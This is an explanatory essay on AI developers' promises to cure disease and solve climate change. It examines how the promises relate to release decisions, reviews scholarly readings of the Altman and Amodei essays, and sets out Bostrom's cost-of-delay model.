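# AI developers' promises to cure disease and solve climate change, and their influence on deployment decisions

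## What AI developers promise to solve, and which decisions the promises bear on

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say that AI will help to cure most diseases, slow climate change and solve other problems of that size. They give these aims as reasons for building the systems, raising the money to build them and releasing them. Three companies matter most here. OpenAI, run by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, makes the Gemini models; Demis Hassabis co-founded it and ran it until the summer of 2026. Anthropic makes Claude, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was once OpenAI's vice president of research. All three build *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Google DeepMind also builds *specialised models*, which do one scientific task, such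 as predicting the shapes of proteins.

A *grand-challenge mission* is a developer's stated aim of solving a large human problem with AI. Whether the mission is well founded, for example whether and when AI will cure cancer, is a separate question from whether it changes the company's decisions, such as which models it releases and which it holds back. A company that is right about cancer might still release its products for the money, and one whose decisions are sincerely guided by the hope of a cure might be wrong that AI will deliver it.

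### The official missions

OpenAI's *About* page says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". AGI means roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The About page defines it as AI that is generally smarter than humans, while OpenAI's Charter, which sets out the company's guiding principles, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. When OpenAI was a nonprofit with a staff of 60, its mission was to build safe AGI and spread the benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. The mission no longer includes the word "evenly". Today a nonprofit foundation governs a for-profit *public benefit corporation*, a type of US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

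Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its legal purpose, according to its *Making AI systems you can rely on*, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the company's documents and found that the 2021 version had a slightly fuller goal, the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity. Google DeepMind's mission, as stated on its recruitment page *Finding humour in AI*, is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

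None of these mission statements mentions a disease, and it is hard to see how any of them could turn out false. In 2035, for example, people could still disagree about whether Anthropic had failed at the responsible maintenance of advanced AI. The missions may still matter inside the companies. Anthropic tells its staff to put the mission first and describes it as the final arbiter of the company's decisions, which is a strong claim about conduct. When Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, the interviewer said a cynic would call this marketing and rightly asked for specific examples of products and strategy that reflected the mission.

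Curing disease is an explicit goal of some organisations tied to AI developers. The OpenAI Foundation has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to two programmes, one of which covers life sciences and curing diseases. Google DeepMind wants to help solve the biggest challenges facing humanity, and its recruiters list biology, climate and sustainability among its research subjects. The most ambitious goal belongs to Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Alphabet spun out of Google DeepMind in 2021 and that Hassabis also runs. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Solve All Disease?* reported in November 2026 that the company's mission is to "Solve All Disease".

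Even that has no date, and a promise can be tested only if it names an outcome that outsiders can observe and a date by which to check it. Isomorphic has also made a testable promise. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company hoped to take its cancer drugs into clinical trials by the end of the year. Clinical trials test drugs in people in three phases: phase 1 for safety, phase 2 for signs of an effect, and phase 3 for proof in large groups. As of November, according to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, Isomorphic had not yet tested any medicine in humans. Starting a first trial would be a much smaller achievement than ending disease, but anyone will be able to check in January 2027 whether it has happened.

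### Altman and Amodei in 2024

Altman published "The Intelligence Age" on his personal website in September 2024. He wrote that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might be "a few thousand days" away (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). He said only that this was possible. Two thousand days from then would be early 2030, and five thousand would be 2038.

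Altman gave no dates for the benefits. He expected triumphs such as fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics to become commonplace "eventually". The technology writer M.G. Siegler, who quoted the passage, did not mind the over-promising because the stakes were high, and remarked that the vague timelines reduced the risk of under-delivering anyway. The same essay also made a case for building more of what OpenAI needs. Altman argued that AI requires a great deal of energy and many chips, and that computing power must become cheaper. According to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, he warned that if computing power stays scarce, wars could break out and AI could become a tool for the rich.

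A month later, Amodei set out his reasons one by one in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which makes his predictions much easier to argue with. He begins by supposing that "powerful AI" exists (he dislikes the term AGI). It is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields, can work by itself on a task for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment. It runs as millions of copies, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei thought this could come as early as 2026 or could take much longer, and he measures the timelines in his predictions from its arrival.

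He then borrows an idea from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence helps only where intelligence is the scarce ingredient. What he wants to estimate is the marginal return to intelligence in biology, that is, how much faster the research would go with many more brilliant researchers. The estimate goes like this:

1. More than half of the progress in biology comes from a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year. Most are tools for measuring living things or for changing them in a precise way, such as CRISPR, the gene-editing technique.
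2. Talent limits the rate of these discoveries more than money or laboratory time does. The same few people often make several of them. Many could have come years earlier: biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see its use for editing genes. And the successful projects were often small and unfashionable.
3. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue a lot of them at once.
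4. Powerful AI could therefore raise the rate at least tenfold. Ten times the normal rate for five years gives 50 years' worth of progress, and for ten years it gives 100.

Amodei calls the result the "compressed 21st century". He also asks why the speed-up should be tenfold and not a hundredfold. Some experiments have to follow others, and each takes a minimum time that no amount of thinking can shorten, so there is a fixed delay. Over a longer period, however, many lines of work can run in parallel. He is therefore open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, although both are speed-ups of a hundredfold or more.

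He argues that clinical trials, an apparent obstacle, are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge groups of patients to detect any benefit. Drugs with large effects go through faster, as the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 did when regulators approved them in nine months. A delay of about a year per drug would fit within his timeline of five to ten years.

He lists more limits to what AI can do than his critics sometimes acknowledge. Cells and animals can only grow so fast, good data are often missing, and some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict. People also impose constraints, for example through the bureaucracy of clinical trials or by refusing treatments that work. He expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits in time, but not around physical laws, which are absolute.

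In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, Niko McCarty identifies the goals as preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Amodei thinks cancer deaths and cases could both fall by 95% or more, and human lifespan could double. On what he calls an aggressive timeline, everything on his list of predicted advances would happen between about 2031 and 2036. He says he used no rigorous method to make the list and that it will almost certainly prove wrong in its details.

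The forecast depends most on the claim about talent, which has the least support. People who make one discovery after another may be unusually gifted, or they may have the best laboratories, students and grants. Hindsight also makes CRISPR look like an idea that any clever person could have had in 1990, and nobody has counted the equally curious facts about bacteria that led nowhere. Amodei gets from research tools to cures by saying that everything else in medicine mostly follows. Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drugmaker Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, expects less. He told the Financial Times that AI could cut the average development time from 12 years to about eight within a decade. The forecast also counts from the arrival of powerful AI, so if that is delayed, everything in the forecast is too. In a later interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei*, Amodei thought powerful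 AI was just a few years away.

Outside biology and neuroscience, his confidence drops. On climate, he expects AI to improve carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat. He is less sure that AI can end poverty, and he sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy or peace. To promote those, he proposes that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and then offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support the coalition. This would make the benefits a bargaining tool, so it would matter a great deal who controls them.

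### Dates, hedges and second thoughts

Hassabis gave the most famous date in April 2025, when he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that an end to disease was "within reach", "maybe within the next decade or so", as quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *Biotech and enhanced humans* (2025). He also said that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks, as CBS News reported in *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. In his own post about the interview, he wrote much more cautiously that AI could "perhaps one day even solve all disease". ETV Bharat reproduced the post in a news story whose headline, *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*, left out "perhaps one day".

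Hassabis said in the same interview that AGI was five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in two to three years, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). He has not given a new date for the end of disease.

In his September 2025 essay "Abundant Intelligence", Altman wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power (a gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor), AI could perhaps work out how to cure cancer, or else how to give every student on Earth a personal tutor. The Independent's *ChatGPT boss predicts when AI could cure cancer* (2025) reported that he also set a goal of building a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. In the passages quoted in the press, he did not explain why curing cancer might take 10 gigawatts.

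In August 2026, Amodei wrote on X that the line about AI curing cancer had become more a cliché than an inspiration, and that most people thought it deceptive. He wrote that by far the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. He did not retract the prediction, and said the way to win trust was to actually cure cancer.

Altman answered in a podcast interview that some people in AI in effect offer the world a cure for all disease and very cheap goods if everyone else will give up their say over the future. He called this a "terrible sales pitch". The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down… OpenAI chief Sam Altman* compared these remarks with his essay from the year before and called the change a U-turn. That is only partly fair, because Altman objected to asking people to give up control in return for cures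 and did not dispute the medical forecast.

Sam Altman has also defended trading harms for benefits, in remarks that don't mention cancer. In October 2026 he told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026) reported the remark with some scorn. According to *People aren't exactly thrilled at billionaire tech bro Sam Altman* (2026), from the humour site The Poke, the reporter had asked him what makes OpenAI different from Anthropic. The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs* reported that Altman conceded on another podcast that the industry had not done "a great job" of explaining why the possible downsides are worth it.

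### Releasing, restricting, pausing, delaying

A *deployment decision* is a choice about whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make an AI system available. The simplest is to release it to the general public, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in late 2022. *Restricted access* means release only to approved users or for approved purposes, as when Google DeepMind in 2024 offered AlphaFold 3, a version of its protein model, for non-commercial research only. Developers can also delay release. OpenAI announced its early language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but, citing the danger of misuse, held back the full version until November.

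OpenAI's Charter contains a conditional promise to pause. If another project that shares its values and concern for safety comes close to AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. More recently, Altman has said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

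A mission to cure disease or solve climate change can justify either releasing AI sooner or holding it back, so an executive who cites the mission has not yet explained the decision. If AI can save lives, each month of delay means that some people die who could have been saved, which is a reason to hurry. But Amodei opens his essay by saying that the risks are the only thing standing between humanity and a very good future, which is a reason to be careful for the sake of the same cures. OpenAI says in its Charter that it expects safety and security concerns to reduce how much of its research it publishes.

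### The mission argument

To get from a disease to a decision, a developer needs an argument with three steps, here called the *mission argument*:

1. AI can solve the problem.
2. Solving it needs a certain kind of AI, and needs it soon.
3. This developer should therefore build that AI, release it or control it.

Each of these steps needs its own evidence, but developers seldom list them separately, and someone who agrees that AI can help with cancer may accept the rest without noticing.

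Whether AI can solve the problem is a scientific and medical question. AlphaFold, the model for which Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize, predicted the structures of 200 million proteins in one year, when mapping a single one could take years. This is solid evidence that AI can do important work in biology, but much weaker evidence that it can cure disease, because developing a treatment takes much more than knowing a protein's structure.

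AlphaFold also shows why the kind of AI matters. If specialised models like it turn out to do most of the useful research, the hope of curing disease is not a reason to release a new general-purpose chatbot. Amodei would reply that AlphaFold is a proof of principle from a narrow tool, and that the large gains will come from an AI that does everything a biologist does. The case for deploying AI soon rests on the harm that occurs when a beneficial technology arrives later than it could have. One has to weigh that harm against whatever dangers the extra time would reduce.

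The claim that one particular developer should build the technology has the least to do with medicine. It concerns trust and *concentration of capability*, the control of the most powerful AI systems by a few companies, governments or people. Altman spoke frankly about it in an interview with the Indian podcaster Raj Shamani, which Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) reported in November. Shamani asked why so many of the people who started the AI boom, including Amodei, had gone their separate ways. Altman replied that the stakes are so high that people come to trust only themselves to build the technology. He said each thinks a rival's approach is bad and so cannot let power concentrate with that rival. Altman himself thought the world is better off with several AI efforts competing.

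If Altman has described his rivals correctly, several developers each believe that they alone can be trusted, and at most one of them can be right. OpenAI's official mission does not settle the matter in its favour. In its Charter, the company argues that it must be at the cutting edge of AI because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Yet it also says it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others reach the goal, so OpenAI could succeed without building AGI itself.

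Different questions about these promises need different kinds of evidence. A close reading of the developers' texts can show what they promise, what they leave out and how the wording changes from year to year, but not their motives. Economists' models of waiting estimate how much is lost by delay, and the results depend heavily on the risk estimates used. Experiments and clinical trials are the best test of whether AI can do the science, while drug pipelines and research records show how long a result takes to reach patients. Assessing climate claims requires figures for both the emissions that AI might save and those it causes. Surveys record what scientists and the public believe, which is poor evidence of whether a cure will work.

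The only way to tell whether a company's mission influences its decisions is to look at what it released or held back, how it raised money, and who ended up in control. This record is hard to interpret because a company pursuing profit or competing with rivals would often have made the same decisions. The best evidence comes from cases in which a company gave something up to follow its mission.

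## What close readings of the developers' own texts have found

Several scholars have closely read the developers' essays and web pages, examining both what they assert and how their wording influences readers. The most detailed study, Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), compares the two essays of autumn 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett concludes that the two men, who run rival companies and write very differently, both persuade by making advanced AI seem inevitable and their own companies seem indispensable. If he is right, each essay leads readers to the last step of the mission argument, that its author's company should build the AI, without arguing for it.

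### Four rhetorical moves in two essays

Emilio Barkett, of Columbia University, used critical discourse analysis, in which the analyst asks which words a writer chose, what the writer left out, and how the claims relate to the writer's position in the world. He analysed each essay separately and then looked for what they had in common. He studied only two so that they would be comparable. Both are by chief executives, for general readers, and came out within weeks of each other. Altman's is about a thousand words long and sounds certain throughout, while Amodei's is about ten times as long and full of qualifications, so anything they share is unlikely to be a matter of style.

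Barkett calls the first move *self-exemption*, in which the writer disowns the role of prophet and then plays it. Amodei writes near the start that he dislikes it when AI leaders talk like a prophet "leading their people to salvation", but he goes on to predict the end of most diseases. Barkett does not accuse him of bad faith. He anticipates the objection that any careful writer hedges before making large claims, and replies that a real hedge would narrow the claims that follow, which Amodei's does not. This is too harsh, because Amodei does qualify his predictions. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, would not be surprised if some rare cancers persisted, and thinks existing damage from Alzheimer's may be very hard to reverse. One could still argue that the preface itself changed nothing, but nobody knows what the essay would have looked like without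 it.

*Teleological naturalization* means presenting something that depends on the choices of particular companies and investors as the next stage of history. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and then writes of "the path to the Intelligence Age", as if that age were bound to follow. Barkett also picks out Altman's phrase "deep learning worked", which leaves out years of disputed technical choices and enormous spending. Amodei is even more explicit in the preface to his essay, where he writes that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem "inevitable" unless the risks derail everything. But he gives "powerful market forces" as the reason, so he openly acknowledges the role of money.

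In a *qualified acknowledgment*, the writer admits a problem, then explains why it will not matter much. Altman concedes that AI will disrupt jobs, then points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. A journalist noticed the same habit when the essay appeared, writing in Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) that Altman admitted the story would not be entirely positive but did not even bother to counter people's fears.

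The charge is harder to make against Amodei, who spends pages on what intelligence cannot speed up. Barkett grants that this is a real analytical effort, but thinks it makes optimistic numbers look like the result of a calculation. Barkett is right that no model produced the numbers, as Amodei himself says. But he overstates them when he gives the range of possible speed-ups as 10 to 1,000 times. The highest figure Amodei considers for biology is a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, a speed-up of 100 to 200 times.

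The last move, *implicit indispensability*, relies partly on what the writers leave out. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors. In both, "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company. Both writers also say that not proceeding would prolong suffering among the world's poorest people, which, as Barkett observes, puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go slower. The investor Marc Andreessen made that argument more bluntly in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", writing that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and calling such preventable deaths a form of murder.

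Barkett makes two small errors about the wording of Amodei's essay. As evidence that Anthropic's absence is deliberate, Barkett says the company appears only twice, once at the start and once in a passage on democracy, but Amodei names it twice in the opening paragraphs alone. Barkett also quotes Amodei as writing "quasi-religious", when he wrote "essentially religious terms". These errors don't defeat the argument, but they matter more in a study whose only evidence is the exact wording.

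A bigger problem with Barkett's reading is that it is hard to think of an optimistic essay by the head of an AI company that could not be called promotional. Amodei hardly mentioned Anthropic, and Barkett takes this silence as a subtle way of promoting the company. But if Amodei had written at length about Anthropic and its products, a critic could fairly have called the essay an advertisement.

### How a promise can help to make itself come true

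The "imaginary" in Barkett's title is short for *sociotechnical imaginary*, a term that Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced in 2009 when they compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. They defined such imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to bring about. In other words, an imaginary is a shared picture of a good future that powerful institutions support and keep acting out in public. The American government's "Atoms for Peace" programme, which promoted nuclear power, is a standard example. According to *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, an introduction to the idea from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, imagined futures help to justify new investments in science and technology.

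Jasanoff and Kim first applied the concept of an imaginary to governments. Barkett argues that a chief executive's essay addressed to humanity serves the same purpose as a government's science policy paper addressed to citizens, except that voters cannot remove its author as they can a democratic government. That extension seems fair, but an imaginary is supposed to be widely shared, and he has studied only two writers. He accepts this and describes the essays as attempts to create an imaginary, which may or may not have succeeded.

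Before his paper, a reviewer for the British Society for Literature and Science had noted the same gap in *Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, eds, Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2017), finding that the best-known book on the subject said little about how, or whether, some imaginaries come to be widely accepted. The hope of medical miracles did not start with AI companies either. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, reports that Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed 30 years of AI coverage in The New York Times and found hopes for healthcare alongside growing worry about losing control of AI.

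A neighbouring field, the *sociology of expectations*, studies the effects of a promise before anyone knows whether it is true. Suppose a developer promises that its AI will cure cancer. Investors who believe this put in money, talented biologists apply for jobs, and officials start to treat the company as a partner in public health. The money, staff and legitimacy help the company do the research, so the promise becomes more likely to come true than when the company made it.

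A promise can become better founded because people acted on it, so whether the promises are well founded depends partly on whether they change anyone's behaviour. Money can buy chips and laboratories, but it cannot make cells grow faster or a useless drug work. The mechanism is plausible in general, and Barkett relies on it, but he gives no figures for investment or recruitment before and after the essays, so the size of the effect in this case is unknown.

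### Vague terms and moving dates

Hype attracts money only while people believe it, and ordinary hype soon fades because a product arrives and disappoints investors. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why the excitement about AGI has lasted longer. He defines *deep hype* as a long-running pattern of overpromising in which the promised transformation is so large, and so far into an undefined future, that nobody can check the promise in the present.

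Belsunces Gonçalves, of the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, identifies nine areas of uncertainty that sustain deep hype. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people will use it for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

Developers can change the stated purpose of AGI because the term is poorly defined. Researchers do not agree on what "general" means, and OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly set a financial threshold for AGI of at least $100 billion in profits, which has little to do with intelligence. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts AGI with insulin, which has one use, so a failure would be hard to recover from. Hassabis has spoken of AGI curing terrible diseases, finding new energy sources and eventually taking people to the stars. If AGI produced no new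 energy sources, developers could still promise cures.

According to Belsunces Gonçalves, the predicted dates for AGI are useful in a similar way. They have to be close enough to justify funding and light regulation now, but distant enough that no one has to answer for them. He describes AGI's expected arrival as always receding.

Belsunces Gonçalves is right that many of the promises are too vague to check, but the predicted dates have not always moved later. Between April 2025 and October 2026, Hassabis's estimate for AGI moved from 2030 at the earliest to 2028 or 2029. In 2011 Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of AGI by 2028. Legg's forecast, which Belsunces Gonçalves himself cites, is specific because it gives both a date and a probability. Some definitions are also more precise than others. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes abilities that outsiders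 can test, such as proving unsolved mathematical theorems. On this evidence, the charge of vagueness fits Altman much better than Amodei, at least for the technology itself.

Belsunces Gonçalves goes further and says that the ambiguity is "no accident", which he infers from the fact that investors benefit from it. But people who do not know when a new technology will arrive also give wide ranges and change their minds. He suggests that the dates often shift with funding cycles, but he does not test this by comparing each forecast with the company's funding rounds. He calls his paper theoretical, and he does not say how he chose the statements by AI leaders that it relies on. He also asserts that AGI is "not technically feasible", although he earlier described its feasibility as controversial.

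### Attention to the far future

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, makes the more political objection that talk about the far future draws attention and money away from AI systems that already exist. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They say they take long-term risks seriously. They mainly criticize *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions, but much of their criticism also applies to promised cures.

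Loi and colleagues' first complaint is about determinism. If everyone assumes that superintelligence is coming, they argue, people discuss only how to prepare for it, and not which kinds of AI they want or who should build them. They cite Hassabis, who told The Guardian in August 2025 that what AI gives back, even for climate alone, would "far outweigh the energy costs". He may be right, but he weighs a future gain against present energy use as if the gain were certain. Loi and colleagues reasonably ask what happens if AI-designed fusion power comes too late, or if AI helps with energy but not with the water that data centres use.

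Loi and colleagues also object to multiplying small probabilities by very large numbers of future lives. By this reasoning, a 1% chance of saving a trillion future lives is worth 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive, so even a small chance outweighs almost anything that matters today. They point out that the 1% is somebody's opinion, since no one can run the experiment many times and count the results. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure but a weaker reason to give up estimating, because a government that refuses to put a number on a risk still has to decide how much to spend on it.

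Finally, they argue that focusing on outcomes everyone deplores, such as extinction, gives a false impression of neutrality. A focus on curing disease does the same. A company that says it is fighting cancer can seem apolitical because everyone opposes cancer, but who controls the technology and who lives next to the data centre are political questions.

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) makes AlgorithmWatch's case more sharply. Kayser-Bril recalls that American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He thinks AI executives use a different trick, talking about future catastrophes so that present harms look small and only the companies themselves seem able to control what they make. His best evidence is that some executives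 called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and, he says, none of them observed it. He jokes about a secret meeting but considers it more likely that they saw how well the story worked. This would explain the facts, but so would real fear combined with an unwillingness to stop unless others did too.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the distraction claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, but did not consistently make them care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the second experiment, people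 who read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this drop did not recur in the larger third experiment.

So AlgorithmWatch is probably wrong if it means that the public forgets present harms when it hears about distant ones. But its argument also covers officials and funders, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of speeches. The experiment's headlines about benefits come closest to a promise of cures, but the published analysis concentrates on the headlines about risks.

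### Position, salesmanship or belief

As competitors, Altman and Amodei have reason to sound different, yet their essays are similar underneath. Barkett argues that this similarity must come at least partly from the position both companies occupy, at the frontier of a technology with few rules, under public suspicion and with enormous sums at stake. He even calls the result a compulsion and says that Amodei "cannot simply opt out" of the genre.

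Two essays are too few to establish that the companies' position made them alike. Barkett concedes that imitation and shared market pressure may explain part of the likeness, and Amodei, a former OpenAI executive, published shortly after Altman. The study also lacks a comparison case, since Barkett says that no other company is in quite the same position and leaves Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to later research. Essays by optimistic biologists who don't run AI companies would be an even more useful comparison, because if they make the same four moves, the companies' position is not the cause.

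Later in 2026, after Barkett's paper came out, both men criticised the way their industry promises cures. This also counts against a compulsion, since they evidently had some freedom to change what they said. Amodei has written a companion essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", about the dangers of AI and the need to minimise them, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Reading the two essays together makes it harder to dismiss Amodei's concessions about risk.

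The Harvard programme's *Methodological Pointers* recommend interpretation for studying imaginaries, but another reader might sort the passages differently. For example, Barkett classifies Altman's brief admission that the story will not be entirely positive as self-exemption, but it fits his own description of a qualified acknowledgment at least as well. He also says that his method cannot show how audiences respond, so he has no evidence that the essays persuaded anyone.

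OpenAI's website articles evidently sound much less like prophecy than its chief executive's essay does. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted key terms in 424 articles that the company published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. In 2024, references to benefiting humanity appeared 18 times, and "safe" and related words 687 times. However, a search for phrases about benefiting humanity will miss a sentence about curing cancer. Counts can also mislead when a word has several meanings. "Policy" reached its highest count, 143, in 2017, when it mostly referred to the rule by which a system chooses its actions in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, and not to government policy. Wilfley and colleagues caught this only because they looked at the surrounding phrases.

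The obvious alternative to Barkett's theory is that the essays are ordinary business communication. On this view, talk of inevitability keeps a company's valuation high, and talk of helping humanity keeps regulators friendly. When "The Intelligence Age" came out, Siegler wondered whether Altman wanted to help close a funding round of more than $6 billion, though he also thought Altman might just have had spare time.

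Barkett replies that this reading is "not wrong" but incomplete, because it assumes that a chief executive has fixed interests and writes an essay to serve them. In his view, writing to all of humanity about its future also makes the head of a software company a steward of that future, with that role to protect as well. Disclosure rules might be enough to deal with salesmanship, but if the essays create authority, Barkett wants public forums where the companies have to appear as businesses with interests of their own. However, both theories predict the same essays. The business reading needs fewer assumptions, and showing that it is incomplete would require evidence from outside the texts, such as who gained access to governments after publishing.

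A still simpler possibility is that Altman and Amodei believe what they wrote and may be right. Amodei says that he means his predictions "earnestly and sincerely". He could be sincere and still be influenced by self-interest, since people find it easy to believe things that are good for their company. But if AI really will defeat most diseases within a decade or so, an honest account of this would also make enormous claims, admit obstacles and explain why they can be overcome, and its author might well worry about sounding like a prophet. Barkett does not say that Altman and Amodei are wrong about AI, and he could not have found out by his method, because their rhetoric would be much the same whether the predictions were true or false.

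## Models of what it costs to wait

Altman and Amodei suggest that going slower would prolong suffering, and Andreessen says outright that it would cause deaths. Philosophers and economists have tried to work out how large this *cost of delay* is and whether the extra safety would be worth it. When a cure is delayed, the cost is mainly the deaths of people who would otherwise have lived to receive it. One model implies that any risk of human extinction below 97% is acceptable, while another implies that a risk of 0.3% is too high.

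These models are relevant to the claim that the world needs a certain kind of AI soon. They assume the benefits and show what would follow from them, but none of them tests whether AI can cure any disease.

### Bostrom's case for speed

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the idea that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, has also made the strongest formal case for speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that people alive today can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes fairly soon, even at a high risk of catastrophe. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some radical change in medicine, everyone now living will die within decades.

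His simplest model has four premises:

- Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left to live. (Global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age a little over 30, and he rounds the difference.)
- With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.
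- If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies at once.
- Only people who already exist count. Philosophers call this a *person-affecting* view, as opposed to an *impersonal* one, which also counts people who may be born later.

Let p be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching gives the average person an expected (1 − p) × 1,400 years of life, and never launching gives 40. Launching is therefore better if (1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, or p is less than 1 − 40/1,400, about 97%.

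The threshold depends on the ratio between the two lifespans. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, perhaps because ageing proved incurable, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom also accounts for quality of life. If each of those 60 years were twice as good as a year today, they would count as 120, and the threshold would rise to 67%.

One can put the developers' own promises into the same formula, though Bostrom does not. If human lifespan doubled, as Amodei forecasts it could, the average person would have roughly 113 more years to live, and the threshold for acceptable extinction risk would be about 65%. The threshold remains substantial even if the medicine is unlikely to work. Suppose a successful launch has only a 1% chance of bringing 1,400 years of life and otherwise adds nothing. The expected remaining lifespan is then about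 54 years, and the threshold is still 25%.

That is hard to believe. It follows from the formula's assumption that a year of life is worth the same however many a person already has. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. In later versions of the model, he uses estimates from health economics to make each extra year worth somewhat less than the one before. This lengthens the best waiting times but does not overturn his conclusion.

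### How long to wait

A choice between now and never is artificial, because a developer could also launch later, when safety research has made the system less dangerous. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a constant yearly rate m₀ (1 in 40) until the launch and at a much lower rate m₁ (1 in 1,400) after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks at a steady rate r. It is worth waiting as long as the next stretch of safety work saves more people, on average, than die in the meantime. The best waiting time is

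t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The table shows the wait in years that this formula gives for several cases.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | no wait | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | no wait | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
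| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

(The percentages are shares of the remaining risk. A 20% risk that falls by 10% in a year becomes 18%.)

If safety improves very quickly, only a short wait is justified because the work is soon done. If it improves very slowly, waiting is often pointless because people keep dying while the AI hardly gets safer. Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow but not negligible.

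The best launch date in this model depends considerably on the other assumptions. For a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the table gives a wait of about eight months. Economists often *discount* the future, giving later benefits less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, most of the promised centuries count for little, while dying soon still matters almost as much as before, and the wait grows to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, each year of waiting deprives people of that better life, and the best choice is to launch at once.

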